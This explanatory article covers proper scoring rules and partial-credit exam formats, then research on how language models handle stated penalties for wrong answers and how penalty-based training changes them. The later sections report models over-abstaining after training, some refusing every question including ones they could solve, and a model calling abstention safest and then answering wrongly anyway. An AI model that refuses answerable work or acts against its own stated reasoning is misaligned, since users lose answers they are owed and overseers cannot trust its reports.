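In the 1960s several researchers independently worked out how to get candidates to report honestly how probable they thought each answer was. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) credit Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe, and Roby in the United States. Massengill and Shuford also compared the best strategies under existing formats, including elimination, and found that no format limited to a few fixed responses could reliably separate guesses from knowledge.

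The obvious rule, giving candidates whatever probability they put on the right answer, does not work. Our student would expect 0.6 marks from putting everything on Canberra and only 0.46 from an honest report (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so exaggeration pays. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the highest expected score. The best known is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. If r₁ to r_C are the reported probabilities and option k is right, the score is

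S = 2r_k − (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_C²)

The squared probabilities in our student's report add up to 0.46, so the student scores 1.2 − 0.46, or 0.74, if the answer is Canberra, 0.14 if it is Sydney and −0.26 if it is Melbourne. A student who is completely certain of one option scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong. A student who spreads the probability evenly over four options scores 0.25 whatever the answer.

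To see why honesty is best, let p₁ to p_C be what the candidate really believes. The expected score is then

2Σpᵢrᵢ − Σrᵢ² = Σpᵢ² − Σ(pᵢ − rᵢ)²

The candidate cannot change Σpᵢ² by reporting differently, because it contains only beliefs. The other sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every reported probability matches the belief. Any misstatement therefore lowers the expected score, by the sum of the squared differences. If our student claims to be certain of Canberra, the loss is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26, and the expected score falls from 0.46 to 0.20. The same property makes proper scoring rules usable as training rewards for language models. (The Brier score that weather forecasters use is 1 − S, so for them lower is better.)

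### Choosing a confidence level

Certainty-based marking asks for less. The candidate picks one answer and one of three confidence levels. The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced it at University College London (UCL) in 1994, and Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, gives these marks:

| Confidence level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark for a chance p of being right | Best level when p is |
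|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | Above 80% |

The thresholds are the points where the average marks for two levels are equal. A student who is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 marks at level 1, 0.4 at level 2 and −0.6 at level 3, so level 1 is best. Students never have a reason to leave a blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks.

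UCL used this scheme mainly for true-false questions, where nobody should be less than 50 percent sure of their preferred answer. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin also tried smaller penalties of 1 and 4 marks, which lower the thresholds to 50 and 75 percent. With these penalties, our student would choose level 2.

Poorly chosen penalties can discourage honest confidence ratings. Gardner-Medwin describes a similar scheme used elsewhere that deducted 1, 2 and 3 marks for wrong answers at the three confidence levels. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the average marks are 2p − 1, 2(2p − 1) and 3(2p − 1). Anyone more than 50 percent sure should therefore always claim the highest confidence, and anyone less sure should leave a blank. Students who rated their confidence honestly would score lower than those who noticed this.

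| Format | Best response for the student in the example | Marks earned | Marks expected on average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scoring | Choose Canberra | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Elimination, original marks | Cross out Perth and Melbourne | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Elimination, Arnold and Arnold's marks | Cross out all but Canberra | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Probability marking, quadratic rule | Report 60, 30, 10 and 0 percent | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1 |
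| Certainty-based marking | Choose Canberra at level 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |

### Elimination testing in real courses

Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo compared several of these methods on applicants to Israeli universities in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997). No method was best on all four tests. Elimination gave higher scores than negative marking in general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, about the same scores in reasoning with figures, and lower scores in general reasoning. Averaged over the four tests, the scores were similar.

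In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013) had life science students at Swansea University answer the same 25 five-option questions in both formats. With elimination, the average score rose from 44.0 to 48.3 percent for 136 first-year students and from 34.6 to 38.0 percent for 40 second-year students.

The marking scheme alone could produce gains of this size. It gave three-quarters of the full mark to a student who had narrowed a question to two options, while guessing between them under the ordinary penalty earns three-eighths on average. A student who did this on three of the 25 questions would gain an average of 4.5 percentage points by switching formats.

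Bond and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores in either format, but this is weak evidence that the formats treat them equally. With ordinary negative marking, first-year men outscored first-year women by 3.8 points, and in a group of this size the true difference could plausibly have been anything from about −1 to 9 points. First-year students reported somewhat less stress with elimination, while second-year students reported nearly the same stress in both formats. The test was voluntary practice, with free textbooks and chocolate for taking part, so students had little reason to be anxious.

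The Belgian university KU Leuven, which had turned down Ghent's higher pass mark, tried elimination testing in exams that counted. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which used Arnold and Arnold's marking scheme with 683 medical students in two year groups. One group took paediatrics with elimination and gynaecology with negative marking, and the other did the reverse. All questions had five options.

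Students left fewer questions blank with elimination, by an average of 5.3 percentage points (3.9 to 6.4 across the four sittings). They also committed to a single answer on fewer questions, by an average of 11.2 points. Roughly a third of the responses that kept two or more options open therefore replaced blanks, and two-thirds replaced single answers.

Vanderoost and colleagues take the fall in single answers as a sign of less guessing, but they note that cautious students may instead have kept a second option open when they were fairly sure of the first. Doing so loses points under Arnold and Arnold's marking scheme.

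In gynaecology, elimination also removed a gender gap in blanks. With negative marking, women left about 8.5 of the 80 questions blank and men about 7. With elimination, the figures were about 3 for women and 3.5 for men. (Paediatrics had no clear gap to remove.)

The researchers found no significant difference in grades between the formats, after allowing for ability, gender and sitting. This suggests that elimination did not inflate grades, but it does not establish that grades stayed the same. Their model allowed the effect of the format to vary with a student's grade average, and the test they report is for a hypothetical student with an average of zero. The published coefficients imply that a man with a 70 percent average, taking the exam at the first sitting, would score between 0.3 and 1 mark out of 20 higher with negative marking in both subjects. A difference in that direction would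 arise if students admitted doubt when they favoured one answer.

About a quarter of the students answered a questionnaire, and they rated their stress at 3.6 out of 5 with negative marking and 3.1 with elimination. When asked directly which format was more stressful, they were neutral on average, and their slight preference for elimination was not statistically significant.

The wording of the instructions also affects how students answer. An examiner can ask them to cross out wrong options or to mark possible ones, and give the same marks whenever the same options remain. Vanderoost and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Budescu, which found that students took more risks when marking options to keep. After the Leuven exams, some students asked for the version in which they mark possible options.

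### Paying people for their probabilities

Probability marking has mostly been used in laboratory experiments. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys ran one experiment that controlled how much partial information people had and another that used vocabulary questions. In both, scores based on probabilities and scores based on ranking the options were more reliable than right-or-wrong scores.

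In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) gave students at Georgia State University a standard intelligence test of 36 visual puzzles with eight options each. Some students had a single token to place on one option. Others had 80 tokens to spread over the options, and a screen showed what they would earn if each option were the right one. Payments followed the quadratic rule. Putting all 80 tokens on the right option earned $2, putting them all on a wrong one earned nothing, and spreading them evenly earned $1.13 whatever the answer.

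People with 80 tokens put 3.7 percentage points less on the right answers than people with one token, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their earnings, as a share of the maximum, were 17.5 points higher, mostly because of the last dozen puzzles, which were the hardest. The payment rule explains the higher earnings, which do not mean that people solved more puzzles. Someone who has no idea of the answer earns 25 cents on average by guessing with one token, but can get $1.13 with 80.

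Women did worse than men on the traditional paper version of the test, which didn't pay for right answers. When the test gave people 80 tokens and paid for accuracy, women did better than men. Harrison and colleagues conclude that ordinary intelligence tests mismeasure women, and even that women are more intelligent than men once a test takes confidence into account.

This depends on counting the ability to recognize one's own uncertainty as part of intelligence, which the researchers do explicitly. Someone who wants to know only how well people solve puzzles would look at accuracy instead. Caution could also raise earnings without any special insight. Betting everything on one option earns $2 × p on average, where p is the chance that the option is correct. This beats an even spread only if p is above 56 percent, so on hard puzzles a person who habitually hedges will earn more than one who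 usually bets everything on one option. Harrison and colleagues think ordinary risk aversion has little effect on how people place their tokens, but people may tend to hedge for other reasons.

### Certainty-based marking in medical exams

UCL has the longest record of using such a format in exams that count. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-false questions and more than 300 students. Reliability was 0.924 with certainty-based marks and 0.887 with a count of right answers.

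As with formula scoring, higher reliability could simply mean that students were consistently cautious or bold. Gardner-Medwin therefore checked how well scores on half the questions predicted the number of right answers on the other half. The correlation was 0.829 for certainty-based scores and 0.814 for plain counts of right answers. Among the weakest third of students, for whom passing was in doubt, the correlations were 0.460 and 0.428. So the confidence ratings added some information about knowledge, but not much.

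Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, expresses the gains as extra questions. The analysis used a modified score, which adds a small bonus for good confidence judgments to the percentage of right answers. Modified scores on one set of questions predicted modified scores on another as well as a plain count of right answers would predict itself on a test with 57 percent more questions. For predicting plain accuracy, the gain was equivalent to only 16 percent more questions. Most of the improvement in reliability therefore came from measuring how well test-takers judge their own answers, which ordinary exams do not measure.

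Whether that is a fault depends on the exam's purpose. Gardner-Medwin argues that a lucky guess is not knowledge and that a firm misconception is far worse than acknowledged ignorance, which is reasonable for medical training. But employers and universities who see only one grade cannot tell a knowledgeable student with poor judgment from a less knowledgeable one with good judgment. Reporting accuracy and the bonus separately would solve this.

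The format did not seem to favour either sex. Among 190 women and 141 men at UCL, the percentage of right answers at each confidence level did not differ significantly by gender, in practice or in exams. Both sexes were more cautious in exams. These students had already used the format a lot, so the result may not hold for people new to it.

### Does practice improve calibration?

Most UCL students were well calibrated by the time of their exams, meaning that their accuracy at each confidence level fell within the right range. Overconfidence lost students more than 2 percent of the marks on 3.1 percent of papers, and underconfidence did so on 18 percent. Gardner-Medwin attributes this good calibration to practice with feedback, and remarks that students stop being brash after a few negative marks.

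That is plausible, but the UCL figures cannot confirm it without a comparison group that had not practised. In the online practice tests, students often lost marks overall through confident errors, while in exams their confidence judgments typically added 2 to 5 percentage points. However, they had also studied the subject between the practice tests and the exams, and students who have corrected a misconception will look better calibrated even if they are no better at judging uncertainty.

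Other evidence is thin and mixed. Bradbard and Green followed 29 statistics students through five tests in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests* (1986), and concluded that elimination reduced guessing, with a larger effect as the course went on. But Arnold and colleagues described psychology students who kept labelling too many answers as guesses despite feedback.

Better calibration does not necessarily bring more knowledge. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019) found that using the format in practice tests at Radboud University in the Netherlands made students like the course more but did not raise their final exam scores.

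### Why large exams rarely use these formats

In 1966, Massengill and Shuford saw the beginning of "a revolution in psychometrics", but the revolution did not come. Gardner-Medwin called it a puzzle that students took so readily to certainty-based marking while teachers used it so little. Nobody seems to have studied the reasons directly, but the trials suggest several.

Formats that credit partial knowledge can take longer. Leuven students agreed strongly, at 4.4 out of 5, that elimination took longer than negative marking. Even those who knew an answer had to mark every other option as wrong, on exams of up to 80 questions. An examiner could use the extra time to ask more questions instead. If rating confidence adds more than about 16 percent to the time per question, a longer ordinary test would predict students' knowledge better than the UCL format did. But these formats don't always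 take longer. In the intelligence experiment, people with 80 tokens spent less time on the hardest puzzles than people with one token, probably because they could stop and spread their tokens evenly.

Candidates also need training. The Leuven students had a lecture and an online practice module, after which 95 percent said that the instructions were clear. A university can arrange this for a few hundred students, but a national exam would have to reach every school, and pupils whose schools prepared them badly would be at a disadvantage, as already happens with simpler rules. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports a trial at the University of Ljubljana in which 78 percent of medical students considered the format fair and 94 percent considered it useful, but students felt they would need more practice before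 it counted towards their grades.

The resulting scores can look alarmingly low. A UCL student with 80 percent of answers right typically got about 50 percent of the maximum certainty-based mark. Gardner-Medwin's bonus was a response to this. *Using certainty-based marking*, the guide for the widely used online course system Moodle, gives the example of a student who is right 80 percent of the time. If the student chooses the same certainty level for every answer, they can average at most 1.2 marks per question. A student with the same accuracy who averages 1.5 marks has separated reliable answers from doubtful ones, and earns a bonus of 3 percentage points, which raises the score to 83 percent.

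Proper scoring rules make honesty the best policy for a candidate who wants the highest average score, but a pass mark can give candidates a reason to misstate their confidence. Under certainty-based marking, a student who needs three more marks to pass and has one question left should claim the highest confidence even if only 30 percent sure. Students would also have less reason to rate their confidence carefully if they expected examiners to raise their scores to make up for poor calibration. Gardner-Medwin made this adjustment in the analysis of the 17 exams, giving miscalibrated students the scores they would have earned at the right confidence levels, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration.

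Some teachers and students at Leuven objected to partial credit in medicine, because a student could earn marks without ruling out a dangerous option. Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, partial knowledge always earns less than half a mark per question, so nobody could pass on partial knowledge alone.

Software is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for ordinary courses. Moodle offers certainty-based marking for true-false, single-answer, numerical and short text questions, so this method, unlike elimination, does not need a list of options.

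## Language models that are told the penalty

A student who knows the scoring rule may still misjudge their chances or dislike losing marks. Researchers have tested language models for similar failings by stating a scoring rule in the question and checking whether the model answers or abstains as needed to maximize its expected score. Most models fall well short of this. Many abstain more when the question mentions abstaining, but few adjust enough to the size of the penalty.

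### Four models on SimpleQA

The open rubrics in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment gave 1 mark for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these marks into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so the credit that matches a penalty of L is the break-even probability, L/(1 + L). For example, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a credit of 0.75. People can respond differently to a credit for abstaining than to the matching penalty for errors, but a small comparison suggested that models do about equally well under both. The rubric also stated the break-even probability, so the models did not have to work it out from the marks.

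In February 2026, the researchers asked four models from the second half of 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a consistency check, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the response becomes "I don't know". When the rule said never to abstain, the model picked the better of the two answers instead. The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

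| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

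When the question did not mention scoring, the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44 to 14 percent of questions but lowered its accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would drop it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, so the same developer would keep it. At zero penalty, the gain is partly by design, because the check never abstains at that setting.

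Stating the rule also changed how the models answered. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when it had no rule, and its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when it was told always to guess. In a separate run without a stated rule, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6 against 16.0 percent). When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini (21.8 against 20.2 percent). When the rule instead took off one mark for each error, telling Grok 4 about it raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22.

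In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore below the threshold, which is 75 percent at a penalty of 3 and 90 percent at a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the scores alone allow another explanation. Suppose the penalty is 3 marks and a model is right 60 percent of the time. It might answer because it is poorly calibrated and puts its chances at 90 percent, or it might correctly put them at 60 percent and fail to apply the rule. Either way, it loses an average of 0.6 marks per question.

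### Models that keep answering

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that "I don't know" would score zero and that an error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked for the answer with the highest expected reward. In a control version, they offered "I don't know" as a reply without mentioning any penalty.

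On 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, no model abstained at any penalty. Depending on the model, between 6 and 36 percent of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. Even a model that answers every question and gets 6 percent wrong loses about 5 points per question on average.

The models also hardly ever abstained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence of a failing, because they got 85 to 96 percent of the problems right. At a penalty of 5, a model with 96 percent accuracy gains 0.76 points per question on average by answering everything, which is a bad policy only at the highest penalties.

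With a penalty, some models did abstain more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which accuracy ranged from 24 to 74 percent. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9 percent of the questions with no penalty and 20.8 percent with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. Both changes were in the right direction, but with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is 99 percent sure, and GPT-4o still answered almost four-fifths of these very hard questions.

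Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that instructions cannot override training that rewards any answer over none, and then trained models under a penalty instead. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a salary problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the five-point penalty, but it gave a wrong number anyway.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did no better. It tested ten models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

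The prompt may have contributed to this. It listed abstaining as an option worth zero, but then asked models to "provide your best answer". A second version kept that request but told models to consider their confidence and abstain if it was too low. The results hardly changed.

### Misjudged chances or an ignored rule?

Wang and colleagues also had the models state their confidence in each answer. They could then calculate what each model would have scored if a program had submitted only the answers whose stated confidence was above the break-even probability. Any improvement would come from applying this rule, since the answers and the stated confidence stayed the same.

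On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models averaged −0.73 when they decided for themselves whether to answer and −0.19 when the program decided. The researchers divided scores by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, and abstaining on everything scores zero. About three-quarters of the loss came from models answering when their own stated confidence called for abstaining, and the rest came from stated confidence that was too high.

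Models differed in how much of their loss came from not applying the rule and how much came from poor calibration. GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09, so most of its loss came from not applying the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from −0.78 to −0.46. Its stated confidence averaged 85 percent, but it got most of the questions wrong, so poor calibration was its larger problem. Calibration was often much better on easier questions. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 6 on a subset of GPQA.

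This comparison takes a model's stated confidence as its actual estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a different internal estimate that fits its decisions better.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, separated the two problems differently, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models from 2024. In one test on GPQA, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the questions. When the researchers posed the same choice as a pure gamble among four options, with no science question, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. They could apply the rule on its own, but mostly failed to apply it while also answering a question.

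The model did better when it answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer in three separate requests. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, this raised its average score from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made little difference. Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate requests, which raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. All these scores are still negative, so the models' confidence must often have been too high as well.

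The separate requests could also make models too cautious. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong one lost only one, even a blind guess on a four-option question would gain points on average. The models still refused some questions, and their average score on GPQA was 0.36, compared with 0.41 when they weren't told the scoring.

Some refusals resembled loss aversion. In one example, a model was 95 percent confident and faced a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer. It declined to answer on the grounds that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average. A person would have to weigh losses about 2.4 times as heavily as gains to turn down that bet. But one transcript is not enough to establish that the model is consistently loss-averse, and the same models usually answered too often when the penalty was high.

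### Wording matters more than the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether a rise in abstention means that a model is following the rule. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open model families from 2024 and 2025. With 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), they are far smaller than leading commercial models. Moon gave each model 500 trivia questions twice, once with the rule in Kalai and colleagues' exact wording and once with an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

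| | No rule | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, even without a scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent had almost no effect, and without the line it slightly reduced abstention. The models abstained just as much at a threshold of 50 percent, so the 91 percent in the second row doesn't show that they responded to the high threshold.

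The wording of the prompt also affected how often models abstained. At a threshold of 75 percent, the full rule produced an abstention rate of 20 percent. In control tests at the same threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35 and 10 percent, and a version with point penalties produced 24 percent. Asking for a short reply lowered the rate to 9 percent. Telling models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, with no scores or threshold, raised it to 55 percent.

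Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed estimate could justify. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50 percent should not answer it at 75 percent, because the required confidence has gone up. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this pattern on 13.5 percent of the questions on average, and on 40 percent for one version. (The rule's wording could have changed a model's estimate, which would explain some of these reversals.)

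In another test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate anything. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 50 percent but not at 90. In such cases, a model that followed the rule would go from always giving the answer to never giving it, a change of 100 percentage points. The actual change was about 4 points, after allowing for how much the models' choices changed when the rule required the same choice at both thresholds.

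Poor calibration cannot easily explain this failure, since Moon supplied the probability. It may be part of the explanation for two of the four model families, which gave their own estimate about as much weight as the supplied one. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied a supplied probability much better, with changes of 46 and 31 points. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

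Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 four-option questions under thresholds from 0 to 100 percent. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 percent.

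According to Moon, the large models in that experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions even at a threshold of 10 percent. With four options, a test-taker with consistent probabilities would never abstain at a threshold below 25 percent.

Moon cites two other experiments on the effects of instructions and marks, and both need careful interpretation. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from each question and offered four points for a right answer, with a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. The instruction about abstaining affected the models more than the size of the penalty did. But answering breaks even when the chance of being right is only 11, 20 or 33 percent, depending on the penalty. A model that gives every option almost no chance of being right should abstain at all three penalties,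 and one that gives a wrong option a high chance should answer at all three. Even a model that perfectly maximized its expected score might therefore hardly react to a change in penalty.

The other, *I-CALM* (2026), found that models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Some of this is rational. With a reward of a for abstaining and a penalty of L, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above

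(a + L)/(1 + L)

If a is 0 and L is 1, the threshold is 50 percent. Adding half a point to the reward a raises the threshold to 75 percent, while adding half a point to the penalty L raises it only to 60 percent.

### Why the results differ

To follow a scoring rule, a model must treat abstaining as an option, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon's extra line mainly affects the first of these, so it can raise abstention a great deal without making the model any better at deciding which questions to answer.

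The *Nature* results are compatible with this. The four models responded to the threshold but not enough, so they abstained more and still lost marks. It is less clear why Wang and colleagues saw almost no response in models of about the same age. Their prompt gave only the marks, while Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold. Wang and colleagues also used different questions and smaller models from the same families, such as GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5. The choice between marks and thresholds had little effect on Moon's small models, but nobody has tested it on the four *Nature* models. The newest commercial models in these comparisons date from late 2025, so their successors may respond differently.

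A positive score does not prove that a model follows the threshold either. At a threshold of 75 percent, OLMo 2 32B, one of Moon's larger models, earned 0.33 marks per question more than it would have by always abstaining. But its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, at 40, 36 and 37 percent for thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. It gained marks at 75 percent because it happened to abstain often enough, and on suitable enough questions.

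A program outside the model can apply the threshold reliably, but its results depend on accurate probabilities. Moon asked the small models whether their answers were true, converted their replies into probabilities using questions with known answers, and had a program give only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. The program answered 46 percent of the questions at a threshold of 50 percent, 17 percent at 75 percent, and 4 percent at 90 percent. At the 50 percent threshold, it clearly outscored the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another with many obscure subjects, the program answered too often. At the 75 percent threshold, it scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

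## Language models that are trained under a penalty

A model that ignores a penalty stated in its prompt may still respond to one during training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained small language models with a penalty for wrong answers. Most of the models then made far fewer errors, but many also stopped answering questions they could have got right, and some stopped answering altogether.

### How the training works

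A ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is a penalty of 1, so the break-even probability is one half.

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model responds to the same question several times. A program scores each response and calculates its advantage over the rest of the group. For a response with reward r, this is

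(r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The program then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The last three columns of the table show r minus the group average.

| Eight responses to one question | Group average | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −1.375 |
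| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 right, 5 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | – | −0.75 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Abstaining becomes more likely when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, so the threshold is again one half. The model can learn to abstain only if the group includes an abstention, but it learns nothing if all eight responses are abstentions.

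Training for accuracy alone gives errors and abstentions the same reward, so in a group of one error and one abstention, both have an advantage of zero. The ternary reward scores errors below abstentions, which gives the abstention an advantage of 1 and the error an advantage of −1.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in this way. The table gives average percentages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

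| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy alone | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy alone | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

After ternary training, Llama got almost as many questions right as before and made less than half as many errors. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 38 to 60 percent. Qwen's number of right answers fell more. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen got 3.6 percent right and 5.3 percent wrong, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

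Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5 4B, each with a different penalty, on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. The last two columns show marks per question under two marking rules.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with 1 mark off | Score with 10 marks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
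| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The penalty of 10 lowered it by about 26 points, which is worthwhile only if errors really are that harmful. The copies can also work in sequence, starting with the most cautious, with each copy passing the questions it declines to the next. This got 90 percent of the problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts, compared with 91 percent for taking the most common of 16 answers from the copy trained without a penalty.

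The same researchers trained the smaller Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles at one point in training, before that rate fell to 10 percent. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle.

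That was far from the best response to the penalty. When the researchers deducted 20 marks for each error, the model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 marks per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores zero. Training with the harsher penalty had kept the model from learning a policy it was capable of.

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that ternary training can fail early. They took the same two models as Wei and colleagues and trained them on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, most of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining contained only errors and abstentions, like the third row of the first table. Every such group makes abstaining more likely, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question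 and stopped learning.

Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. If at least one response is right, abstentions get −1, the same as errors. If none is right, abstentions get 1. In a first stage, half of the questions use a reward for accuracy alone, so that groups without a right answer cannot push the model towards abstaining. When all the questions in the first stage used that reward, the model completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not bring abstentions back because there were none left to reward.

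With this remedy, Llama got 42.7 percent of the questions right and 16.7 percent wrong, compared with 34.9 and 11.5 percent under the ternary reward. Qwen got 26.3 percent right and 24.2 percent wrong, compared with 11.9 and 5.1 percent. If each error loses one mark, as it does under the ternary reward, the remedy raises Llama's score per hundred questions from 23.4 to 26.0 but lowers Qwen's from 6.8 to 2.1. The remedy is therefore better for Qwen only if the penalty for an error is smaller than that.

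The extra errors occur because training treats a question as answerable after a single success. A model that is right 10 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, so training would often discourage it from abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

### Why a model can stop answering questions it can solve

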